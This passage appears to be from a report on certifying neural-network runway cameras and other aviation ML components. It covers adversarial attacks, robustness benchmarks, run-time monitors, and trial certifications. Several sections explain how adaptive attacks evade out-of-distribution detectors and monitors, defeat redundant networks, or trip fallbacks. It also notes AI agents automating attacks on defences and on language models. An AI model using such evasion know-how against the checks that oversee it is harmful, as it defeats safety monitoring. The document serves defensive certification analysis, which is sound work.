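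*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Four of the later studies broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen defences. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so many published defences may never have faced a determined attacker.

The umbrella study found a similar result with a drone. PercepGuard, a published defence, raises an alarm if the tracked box does not move as a pedestrian would. It detected 60.7% of the original attacks. After Xie and colleagues redesigned the umbrella patterns to keep the motion plausible, it detected 2.8%, and the attack lost little of its effect. A second defence, VOGUES, detected 52.4% of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised an alarm for an ordinary umbrella 66.3% of the time. The researchers had to rebuild part of VOGUES,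 so this result is weaker evidence against the original.

### Benchmarks and automated search

A benchmark fixes the attack so that results are comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks image classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. According to the paper, a large study with AutoAttack produced more accurate, usually lower, robustness figures for almost all the defences it covered. One 2020 network, for instance, had 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas its developers had reported 58%.

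The ranking excludes defences that rely on randomness, run their own optimisation, or remove the search direction, as the rounding example does. Such defences often make the search harder without making the network more robust. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks on the networks they rank, in case a new defence withstands AutoAttack but not other attacks.

In the published model tables, whose newest entries date from 2024, the best CIFAR-10 classifier stays correct on 73.71% of pictures when AutoAttack may change every pixel value by up to eight grey levels. At the same limit, α,β-CROWN could prove a correct and stable answer for only 35.5% of pictures on the VNN-COMP network mentioned earlier. These figures come from different networks, but any single network's true robustness lies somewhere between the share of pictures that a verifier can prove and the share that attacks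 fail to break, so a certifier who sees only the attack result has only the upper end of the range.

AI agents can now do part of the attacking. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each defence and had them produce images that defeat it. One agent broke 75% of 24 simplified defences from a training course but only 13% of 51 implementations from research projects, where the best agent broke 21%. Those results are from March 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages no longer reflect what automated search can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

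Carlini and colleagues considered 211 defence papers with published code for their benchmark. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, and only 46 defences ended up in the benchmark. An applicant who relies on a published defence would need a version that testers can still run years later.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For each training picture, a search first finds the change within ε that causes the largest error, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of

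max error(*f*(*x′*)) over all *x′* with distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

If each search takes ten steps, training costs about eleven times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a network gets a good reading on 95% of pictures from the runway's edges alone, and on 99% when it also uses a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels. A change of two grey levels per pixel can reverse the texture but barely affects the edges. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the texture, so its accuracy falls back to 95%.

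The table shows results from Croce and colleagues. An attack may change each pixel value by at most eight grey levels for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Pictures | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, most robust version | 92.16% | 67.73% |
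| CIFAR-10 | Most robust network of any design | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two networks combined | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, most robust version | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet | Most robust network of any design | 78.62% | 59.68% |

For the same design, ordinary accuracy falls by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 on ImageNet. Larger networks recover much of this loss. The combined network is even more accurate than the ordinary WideResNet, but it is also far larger, so the comparison does not show that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy. The combined network may also be too large for an aircraft computer.

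A certifier would have to accept more errors on common inputs in exchange for fewer under attack. Let *c* be the ordinary accuracy lost, *g* the accuracy gained under attack, and *a* the share of pictures that attackers alter. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if

*a* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

Attackers would have to alter more than 26% of all pictures before the ordinary network in the ResNet-50 pair made more errors than the robust one. For the WideResNet pair, the figure is 3.7%. No airline faces attacks on that scale, so the ordinary network does better on a simple count of errors.

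However, some errors are more dangerous than others. Other equipment may catch nearly all natural errors, while an attacker can choose the worst moment and cause an error on every picture. If one natural error in 10,000 led to an accident but every successful attack did, the threshold for the WideResNet pair would fall from 3.7% to about one picture in 260,000. The choice then depends on how often attacks occur, which nobody knows.

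Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate in fog. On CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial fog, the ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a runway camera will certainly encounter fog. EASA's objective LM-13 covers both adverse weather and adversarial test cases, so an applicant who retrains a network to pass one part could fail the other. It is safer to set the accuracy required for ordinary flights, including those in fog, and then choose the most robust network that achieves it.

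### Making attack tests count as evidence

An attack test could support an approval if the applicant set its terms in advance. The plan would describe the attacker: what they know about the network and its defences, what they can alter, how many attempts they get, and which error they want to cause. For the runway camera, the plan might assume an attacker who has a second-hand unit, can place a panel of up to two metres beside the runway, and wants a sideways error of more than five metres. The result would not apply to an attacker with a projector.

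The testers should be independent of the developers, who have reasons to stop early. Boeing gave the Berkeley team TaxiNet without describing its training images, and the team drew its first conclusions before learning more. This is a good way to test for natural failures because it keeps the developers' assumptions from guiding the search. For an attack test, however, independent testers should get the weights, the training details and a full description of every defence, because an adaptive attack depends on them.

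A stopping rule is harder to set. Time alone is a poor measure, because a weak method can run for months. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a network still classified 29 of 50 images correctly after PGD, but two of AutoAttack's attacks reduced that to 26, so testers who stopped after PGD would have missed three failures. A better rule would require several unrelated methods, at least one of them adaptive, and would let testers stop only after the last few methods had found nothing new. The authority could also plant known weaknesses in a copy of the network, much as VNN-COMP uses problems with known answers, and require testers who found only half of them to keep searching.

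The result of an attack test should expire. Operators could have the frozen network attacked again every year and whenever someone publishes a substantially better method. Automated search makes this practical, though testers would have to update their tools as often as attackers do. A new failure need not ground the aircraft, but the manufacturer should have agreed beforehand how to respond, such as by restricting use at certain airports or setting a deadline for replacing the network.

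## Monitors, fallbacks and redundant networks

Proofs, sampling and attack tests all examine the network itself. A manufacturer can also assume that the network will sometimes be badly wrong, and design the rest of the system to keep the aircraft safe when that happens. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component can be acceptable even if it might behave unexpectedly, as long as the architecture around it keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

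Aviation already treats complicated conventional equipment this way. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common pattern in which a simple monitor checks a complicated function and cuts off its output when the function goes wrong. Developers build the monitor to level A and the complicated function only to level C. By the same logic, a monitor and a fallback at level B might let the runway network stay at level C, the highest level EASA accepts at first. Trial projects that use such designs include a runway sign classifier and the runway alignment system that Paul, Prince and colleagues studied for the FAA.

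Fenn and colleagues list what current practice demands when the parts around the network are at level A:

- The network must still reach at least level C. The manufacturer may also claim the reduction only once, so it cannot lower the level for a satellite receiver that backs up the camera and again for a monitor inside the camera unit.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
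- No failure of the network may disable the monitor.

They expect that partitioning, which keeps one program from interfering with another, can meet the last requirement. They are unsure whether a neural network can meet the other two, and adversarial inputs make the requirement for complete detection especially hard to meet.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

The usual name for this design is run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), numbered F3269, offers it as an alternative or a supplement to assurance at design time. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind but allows for wider use. For the runway camera, it would work like this:

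1. An input manager collects the sensor data, checks that they are valid and consistent, and passes them to the trusted parts of the system.
2. The network, which ASTM calls the complex function, estimates the aircraft's position.
3. A safety monitor compares the network's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
4. If the value crosses the threshold, the monitor commands a switch to disconnect the network and connect a recovery function.
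5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state, here by breaking off the landing and climbing away on a stored path.

Every part except the network needs the assurance level of the function it bounds, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard.

The threshold must leave room for delays. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline and is drifting sideways at 2 metres a second. If the monitor and switch need one second, the aircraft drifts 2 metres before the recovery begins. If the recovery then slows the drift steadily to zero over two seconds, the aircraft drifts another 2 metres. The threshold can therefore be no more than 11 metres. The designer must also prevent rapid switching between the network and the fallback, for example by returning control to the network only when the aircraft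 is back within 5 metres.

Nagarajan and colleagues also require that, at every operating point, the system have both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit the operation. For example, at an airport in a narrow valley, an aircraft may be unable to climb away beyond a certain point. Even a perfect monitor would not help there, so the operator could not use the camera on that approach.

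The approach has a good record where the monitor can calculate what is safe without analysing why the autopilot chose its path. Fenn and colleagues find the evidence from aviation compelling and cite work on automatic ground collision avoidance, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and pulls up if necessary. The German Aerospace Center uses a boundary on a map to keep a cargo drone away from populated areas, and ends the flight if the drone crosses it. Ancel et al. (2024) tested small drones at NASA with safety functions that ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

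### Checking what a camera sees

A camera is harder to monitor, because a reading of "three metres left" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The monitor needs another way to detect errors that does not depend on a second learned component with the same lack of evidence. It must detect them early enough for the fallback to take over, and the fallback must be good enough for the rest of the landing.

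*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes run-time monitoring software among the methods that support assurance. This software can check any rule that engineers can express in terms of onboard signals. For example, it can check that a drone is inside a boundary, but it needs a second source of position to check that a runway is where the network places it.

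A satellite receiver is the obvious choice for checking the camera. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and the camera's have one of 1 metre, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 1.8 metres. An alarm set to trigger at a difference of 5 metres would give a false alarm about once in 180 comparisons, or every 36 seconds at five pictures a second. Raising the threshold to 8 metres would reduce false alarms to one in 110,000 comparisons, but an attack that shifted the camera reading by seven metres, already beyond the five-metre tolerance, would then trigger the alarm in only 29% of comparisons.

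Inertial sensors measure acceleration, and a computer uses the measurements to calculate how far the aircraft has moved. A ten-metre jump in the camera reading between two pictures would mean the aircraft had moved sideways at 50 metres a second, so the monitor can reject the reading. Slow changes are harder to detect because inertial errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of about ten metres in 45 seconds, so an attack that shifts the camera reading by the same amount over that time could pass for inertial drift.

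A map supplies the runway's width, length and heading, which the monitor can compare with the shape the network has outlined.

| Check | Catches | Misses | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Large errors | Errors below the alarm limit; all errors while the signal is lost | A false satellite signal |
| Inertial sensors | Sudden jumps | Errors that are constant or grow slowly | An effect that starts early and builds up gradually |
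| Map | A runway with the wrong shape or heading | A runway of the right shape in the wrong place | A shift that keeps the shape plausible |

If the satellite position is accurate enough to check the camera, the autopilot could follow the satellite position instead. Fenn and colleagues raise the same question about any backup that can do everything the network does. One answer is to use the camera for precise positioning and the receiver only to catch large errors. This does not work if the manufacturer added the camera for places where satellite signals are jammed, because the check would be unavailable when the aircraft needs the camera. Under the coverage rule, the aircraft could not use the camera there.

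Fenn and colleagues also report an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main perception system to have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor. A less capable monitor would then overrule a more capable system. This objection is strong in normal operation but matters less under attack, when a crude sensor that the attack has not affected may be more accurate.

### A trial with three monitors

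Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) evaluated monitors for a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested the detector, a small network, on 2,212 synthetic approach images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. Its outline of the runway was wrong in 20.2% of the images under a strict criterion.

One monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it was inside a permitted approach cone. Another compared simple picture statistics, such as brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training pictures. The third compared values in the network's last layer with those from correct detections. The table gives the results per 1,000 pictures.

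| Monitors | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Approach cone | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Picture statistics | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Network's internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 408 pictures to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories and conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

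The monitor based on picture statistics did much better on badly degraded pictures. With the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures and the monitor rejected all of them. But it would not detect a careful attack, because changing every pixel by two grey levels moves the average brightness by at most two levels, and the painted panel beside the runway moves it by about 0.3. The approach cone would not detect the attack either, since at one nautical mile it extends about 130 metres to each side. Dario and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, but they class them as errors inside the training distribution and assign them to monitors that check the network's internal values or outputs.

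*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the network's internal representation contains the structure needed for a prediction, such as features that correspond to the runway. Engineers would have to specify which features should matter and show that those features stay stable when the network is retrained before the monitor could serve as certification evidence.

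### Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

An out-of-distribution detector checks during operation whether inputs resemble the training data, a condition of the performance guarantees that Cima and colleagues discuss. Fenn and colleagues point out that many of these detectors are themselves machine-learning models, and that adversarial inputs are particularly hard to monitor because nobody can specify them in advance.

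*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors on attacked pictures. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. The table shows four of the detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to four grey levels, the patch attack could change pixels within a 60-by-60 square by any amount, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

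| Detector | PGD | Patch | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score (EBO) | 0.12% | 10.64% | 63.79% |
| Network's confidence (MSP) | 4.08% | 22.21% | 60.76% |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDS) | 99.95% | 89.98% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) | 95.23% | 50.99% | 65.11% |

Nine of the 16 detectors scored below 1% against PGD, far worse than guessing. Many detectors treat low confidence as a warning sign, but PGD alters a picture until the network is very confident in the wrong label, so these detectors rate attacked pictures as more normal than real ones. Reversing the alarm would catch the attacked pictures but miss the unfamiliar scenes the detector was meant to find. The two Mahalanobis detectors, which measure how far the network's internal values lie from their usual range, performed well against PGD, but even the better one did no better than guessing against DeepFool.

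These attacks targeted only the classifier. *TriScore* (2026) also reports an adaptive attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. The detector's threshold allows 5% false alarms, and the figures are the shares of pictures that the classifier got wrong without an alarm.

| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
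| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The ordinary test gave a misleading ranking. Swin-T looked safest until the attacker took the detector into account, and then it did worst.

Training a detector to resist attack helps somewhat. *RODEO* (2025) reports a detector whose average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.4% on unaltered images to 69.3% under AutoAttack. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the detector still ranked about three in ten pairs of normal and outlier images in the wrong order. *Learning to Verify* (2026) tests every detector with an attack aimed at that detector's own score. A certifier should require the same test for any monitor that an applicant claims as protection against attackers.

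### Three networks and a vote

Another option is to run several networks and use the majority answer. Identical copies would all make the same mistakes, so engineers use dissimilar redundancy, in which each unit does the same job with a different design.

If three networks are each wrong on one picture in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

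3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶,

or about three in a million. Now suppose that all three networks share one in ten of those errors, perhaps because they learned from the same mislabelled pictures. The shared errors occur on one picture in 10,000, and the vote cannot remove them:

0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁴.

The vote now improves on a single network by a factor of ten instead of more than 300. Triggering the fallback at any disagreement hardly helps, because the networks give the same output when they share an error. The stricter rule would also trigger the fallback on nearly three pictures in 1,000.

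An attacker can deliberately cause errors that redundant networks share. In a simplified example, two weighted-sum networks have weights with the same sign at 60% of the pixels, compared with 50% expected by chance. A change of one grey level per pixel that shifts the first network's reading by 30.7 metres also shifts the second's by 6.1 metres, which exceeds the five-metre limit. An attacker who knows both networks can shift both readings by 18.4 metres by changing only the pixels where the signs agree.

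Inputs built against one model can deceive others, an effect called transfer. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) includes transfer attacks in its tests for this reason. Measured success rates vary widely. Traffic sign attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time in the original papers but 6.67% of the time on the production cars Wang and colleagues tested.

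If an attack on one network transfers to each of the other two with probability *t*, independently, it defeats the majority with probability

1 − (1 − *t*)².

This is 77% at the higher rate and 13% at the lower one. The runway camera could use the middle of three readings, and then the two wrong readings would also have to err in the same direction. But an attacker with a second-hand unit can design a pattern against all three networks at once instead of relying on luck.

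Adding detectors does not help much if they all monitor the same network. The images built to evade TriScore alone also evaded five standard detectors at least 99% of the time.

Different sensors offer better protection than different networks. Altering the image data between the camera and the network does not affect a satellite receiver, and a painted panel at the same temperature as the grass may be nearly invisible to an infrared camera. Fenn and colleagues suggest pairing detection functions that use different sensors and comparing their results. The attacker would then need a separate method for each sensor. An applicant who claims this benefit should measure how well attacks transfer between its own sensors, since results from road signs are of little use in predicting how an infrared camera would respond to a pattern designed for an ordinary camera.

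### When the fallback becomes the problem

Monitors that perform well in research can raise too many false alarms to be usable in flight. At five pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every four seconds. If an approach involves 300 pictures and a single alarm breaks it off, limiting needless break-offs to one approach in 1,000 allows false alarms on only about three pictures in a million. At that rate, a monitor would catch fewer attacks than the published figures for a 5% rate suggest. Requiring three alarms in a row would filter out isolated false alarms, but it would delay the response and do little to prevent false alarms from a snow patch that looks odd in every picture. In the 2017 edition of its practice, ASTM already urged manufacturers to minimise false triggers because they undermine users' confidence.

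A monitor also replaces a wrong output with a missing one. This is worthwhile for the runway camera as long as losing the position with a warning is only a minor failure condition. With two-hour flights, the limit for minor conditions allows one loss in 500 flights, so a monitor that breaks off one approach in 1,000 would be acceptable. If there is no pilot on board, or no other usable guidance, the loss might count as major. The limit would then be one loss in 50,000 flights, and the same monitor would cause losses at 50 times that rate.

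Contingency management covers what the aircraft does after such a loss. The FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses contingency management and run-time assurance as ways to reduce risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI systems. Run-time assurance therefore does not yet remove the need for those standards. The underlying project ended in September 2024, before the strongest of the adaptive attack results above.

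An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. This is easier than steering an aircraft off the runway, because any disturbance that trips the monitor is enough, including a bright light in the camera or a jammed satellite signal. One aborted landing is routine, but a panel beside the runway could make every arriving aircraft with the same camera unit abort its landing, and some of them may be short of fuel. A safety assessment that treats these aborted landings as rare and unrelated would miss this risk.

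The attacker could also exploit the fallback. If the aircraft switches from the camera to a conventional instrument landing receiver, an attacker who can forge that receiver's radio signals has a reason to disable the camera first. The manufacturer would need to include the switch and the fallback in the security assessment, and check that tripping the monitor does not move the aircraft to a system that is easier to attack.

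## Trial certifications and safety arguments

Several research teams have carried out trial certifications of a learned component on paper, producing the requirements, hazard tables and evidence that an applicant would submit. In the trials described here, no team reports attacking the network. All the teams address robustness, but by this they mean coping with noise, poor visibility or ageing parts.

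### An airport sign reader at level D

A neural network's weights do not obviously fit any category in DO-178C. Dmitriev and colleagues proposed treating the trained network as the software's low-level requirements. At levels A to C, a developer must show that tests cover the low-level requirements, which nobody can do for individual weights. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the problem does not arise.

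In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried design assurance on a network that finds airport signs in pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the sign, and the system announces it to the pilot. The pilot can still see the sign, so a failure has little effect on safety.

The trial used 500 pictures from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to detect signs with an average precision of at least 95%, and it exceeded 99% on the combined test pictures. The real pictures were too few to confirm the requirement by themselves, because even with no errors in 50 independent pictures, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The team was demonstrating a method and did not present the trial as a full test campaign.

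One of the eleven development and verification objectives that applied concerns robustness. To meet it, the team tested the network in low light, in poor visibility, and on objects that carry text but are not signs. If a sign was hard to see, the network passed by detecting it correctly or by reporting nothing. A network that never reported a sign would therefore have scored 100% on the robustness tests, although it would have failed the ordinary ones. Reporting nothing is harmless when the pilot is reading the signs anyway, but it could be harmful in a system that should stop an aircraft from entering a runway, where an attacker may want the network to miss signs.

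### Level C with a second network

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues designed the next version to warn the crew or brake automatically, for example when the aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance (*Runway Sign Classifier*, 2023). This use called for level C, so they added a second network of a different design. Different people developed the two networks, using different programming languages and images from different simulators.

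A monitor compares the two results and marks the output invalid if the networks disagree about the sign's type or position. To compare positions, it divides the area the two networks' boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio must be at least 0.32, a threshold the team chose to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. The check is loose, since two boxes of equal size score 0.33 and pass even when one is shifted sideways by half its width.

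The team then went through 23 objectives that come in at level C, leaving out those that machine learning hardly affects.

| Treatment | Number | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Low-level requirements exist, are accurate and comply with the high-level ones; high-level requirements are verifiable; both levels conform to standards and have accurate algorithms; the architecture is compatible, consistent and conforms to standards; test cases, procedures and results for the network are correct |
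| Covered by testing the network instead of the final code | 4 | The code complies with the low-level requirements; the code is robust; test procedures are correct; test results are correct |
| Justified by the architecture | 5 | Derived low-level requirements are identified; low-level requirements are traceable; tests cover the low-level requirements, the code's statements, and its data and control coupling |

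Dmitriev and colleagues explicitly link only the first four objectives in the last row to the two-network design. The fifth, data and control coupling, concerns how parts of the software exchange data and trigger each other. They write that ordinary analysis could handle it, but they did not do that analysis.

For the robustness objective, in the middle row, the proposed method is to run the same inputs through the network and the final code and compare the outputs. Because the network itself serves as the low-level requirements, the code passes if it reproduces the network's outputs, including a wrong answer on an adversarially altered image. Dmitriev and colleagues leave methods for analysing the network's own robustness to future work.

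The two-network architecture protects better against false sign reports than against suppressed warnings. An attacker has to fool both networks in the same way to make the system report a false sign, but can suppress a warning by fooling either one, because the monitor then marks the output invalid. The crew might not find this suspicious, because at the required ten pictures a second, an availability of 95% would allow an invalid output every two seconds in normal operation.

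The five objectives in the last row also depend on the two networks making different mistakes. The team measured how closely the networks' boxes overlap on simulated pictures. This shows how often the networks agree, but not whether they are wrong on the same pictures.

### Three properties instead of a list of objectives

The FAA and NASA are considering Overarching Properties as an alternative for products that existing standards do not fit. An applicant argues that the product has three properties, which NASA's Holloway set out in 2019:

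- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the people responsible for the product want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal ones.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

For the runway camera, intent would fail if the requirements did not cover small changes to the picture. Correctness would fail if the requirements covered those changes but the network did not meet them. A response to painted panels that no requirement calls for would fall under innocuity.

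In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) developed arguments of this kind at the manufacturer GE. Each argument consists of a claim, a reason for believing it, and premises that the applicant must support with evidence. Their first example was a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply, in which one network estimates the battery's charge and another its long-term health. They applied the properties only to the networks and kept existing standards for everything else. The failures they found were minor, so they needed a harder case to test the arguments properly.

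### A runway alignment system at level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The report was written for the FAA but is not FAA policy. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own neural network and an input filter meant to block unsuitable images. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The flight management computer combines the three results and steers through the autopilot. The team assigned the system to design assurance level A, well above what EASA initially accepts for learned components.

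The network is a public model trained on 179,327 simulated pictures. They all show one runway from a camera on the right wing of a small aircraft, so the nose and left-wing cameras would need their own training pictures. The model's squared error is four to six times larger at night than in the other conditions.

Before a picture reaches the network, the software crops it, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 128 by 256 pixels. It then divides the picture into 128 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and replaces each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. Finally, it adjusts the overall brightness and passes only the resulting 128 numbers to the network.

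The developers kept the model this simple so that they could verify it with Marabou. It has fewer nodes than an ACAS Xu network, so proofs about it should be practical, but Paul and colleagues report none. An attacker could also exploit the shrinking, because a white square of four by four pixels is enough to make a whole box count as white before the brightness adjustment, although it covers only a sixteenth of the box.

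The hazard assessment lists six failure conditions, all of which the team rates as catastrophic:

| Part | Failure condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Camera units together | Loss of correction data | The flight management computer may be unable to find the centreline |
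| Camera units together | Hazardously misleading correction data | The computer may choose a wrong path |
| Network | "ANN robustness failure" | Training left out common noise or distortion, and the network gives a wrong result |
| Network | "ANN out-of-distribution" | The inputs have changed, for example after a sensor update; the filter blocks them and the network gives no result |

The examples of a robustness failure in the artificial neural network (ANN) are noise, tilting and stretching, with no attacker involved. The requirement that the team wrote to prevent this failure is even more explicit, calling for training data that include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output. A developer could satisfy it without searching for images that make the network fail.

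The argument for intent is meant to ensure that the training data contain no malicious or incorrect samples. This covers poisoning, but not images that someone alters in flight. The same argument could also expose a more basic gap in the system requirement in the report's tables, which covers calculating the angle to the centreline from the cameras but omits the sideways distance and the accuracy required for either result.

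### Innocuity against an attacker

A network has no separable parts that an engineer can inspect for unwanted functions, so Paul and colleagues argue for innocuity indirectly. Their premises are that the safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the network and its filter, and that a requirement on the network and filter or on downstream equipment mitigates each one. If both premises hold, nothing in the component can cause unacceptable harm.

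The reasoning is valid, but the worked example does not support the first premise. Paul and colleagues count any behaviour that can contribute to an unacceptable effect as a failure condition. A wrong reading caused by a painted panel fits this definition, but the hazard table omits it. They state that the table is not exhaustive and that it is hard to prove an assessment has found everything.

For downstream mitigation, they require the flight management computer to announce a failure when all three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If an attack gives two cameras the same wrong result, the computer announces nothing. Even when the check detects a failure, it may do so too late. An airliner rolling at 60 metres a second and pointing two degrees off the centreline drifts about two metres sideways every second. At five cycles a second, it drifts four metres before the announcement.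 At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training pictures were taken, it drifts 21 metres, nearly half the width of a 45-metre runway.

The table sets out what evidence would support each part of the argument, first for normal operation and then against an attacker.

| What the argument relies on | Evidence for normal operation | Evidence against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment identifies every failure condition | Hazard analysis and tests across the operating conditions | Threat scenarios and adaptive attacks, which can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain |
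| Requirements on the network and filter mitigate it | Training with noise and distortion; tests on separate data | A proof that limits the effect of small changes; separate proofs or attack tests for painted panels |
| Otherwise, requirements on later equipment mitigate it | Tests of the comparison between cameras | Attacks designed to fool two or three cameras together |
| The later equipment meets its requirements | Ordinary verification | The same verification, plus attacks on the complete system |
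| Software prepares pictures in the same way during development, testing and flight | Control of software versions | Attacks that begin with the real scene, before the software shrinks the picture |

Paul and colleagues leave the assumptions in the last two rows to the ordinary certification of the surrounding equipment. Dividing the work this way could let an attack go unnoticed. The team that verifies the shrinking software would find that it calculates the 16 brightest pixels correctly, and the team that verifies the network would start from the 128 numbers. Neither team would necessarily test how a white square beside a runway affects the steering.

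### A lighting system and its recorded doubts

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applied EASA's objectives and the Overarching Properties to the same product. The product, ADIMA, identifies devices plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring how voltage changes with current. The trial used light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in four colours. Cabin lighting would need level D, and emergency lighting would need level A. Mistaking another device for an LED could cause a fire.

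ADIMA uses two small networks. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each measured curve, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar device. If the error is small, a classifier names the colour. The classifier made no errors on the 1,600 curves used for training and validation. But it also assigned a colour to every motor and empty socket, usually with complete confidence, so the system depends on the autoencoder to reject such inputs first.

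Luettig and colleagues also varied the temperature and the cable length. The temperature test accidentally included a different type of green LED, which the autoencoder accepted because its curve resembled that of a normal blue LED. This is the closest any of the trials came to an adversarial input. It shows why a check for unfamiliar inputs is not enough, since an attacker would try to build a device that looks familiar.

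They list 13 EASA objectives that the project did not cover, including the safety assessment and the generalisation bounds. Some of these do not apply at level D or were outside the project's scope. LM-13, which calls for adversarial test cases, is neither on this list nor among the objectives they consider inapplicable, so they appear to count it as covered, although they do not report running any attacks. They class IS-03, which requires the applicant to verify its security controls, as inapplicable.

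Writing the Overarching Properties argument for emergency lighting revealed a different kind of gap. Luettig and colleagues recorded "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument:

- Nobody can show that the description of the operating conditions is complete, or that the data represent them.
- It is unclear which model parameters and analysis methods are enough to validate the model.
- The developers may have overlooked types of device that the system should reject.
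- No measure shows when there are enough test data.
- Unintended behaviour may have causes that the developers have not considered.

None of these defeaters mentions an attacker, but the third and fifth could cover one. A certifier could make the third more specific by asking what happens if somebody builds a device with the curve of a blue LED. The developers would then have to answer with a test, a design change or an argument that nobody could connect such a device.

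### Applications for real approval

Real projects have moved ahead alongside these trials. EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* is dated 19 April 2022. Monzon Diaz explains in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* that it supplements two certification specifications for small aeroplanes by prescribing EASA's first guidance for AI level 1, the advisory level.

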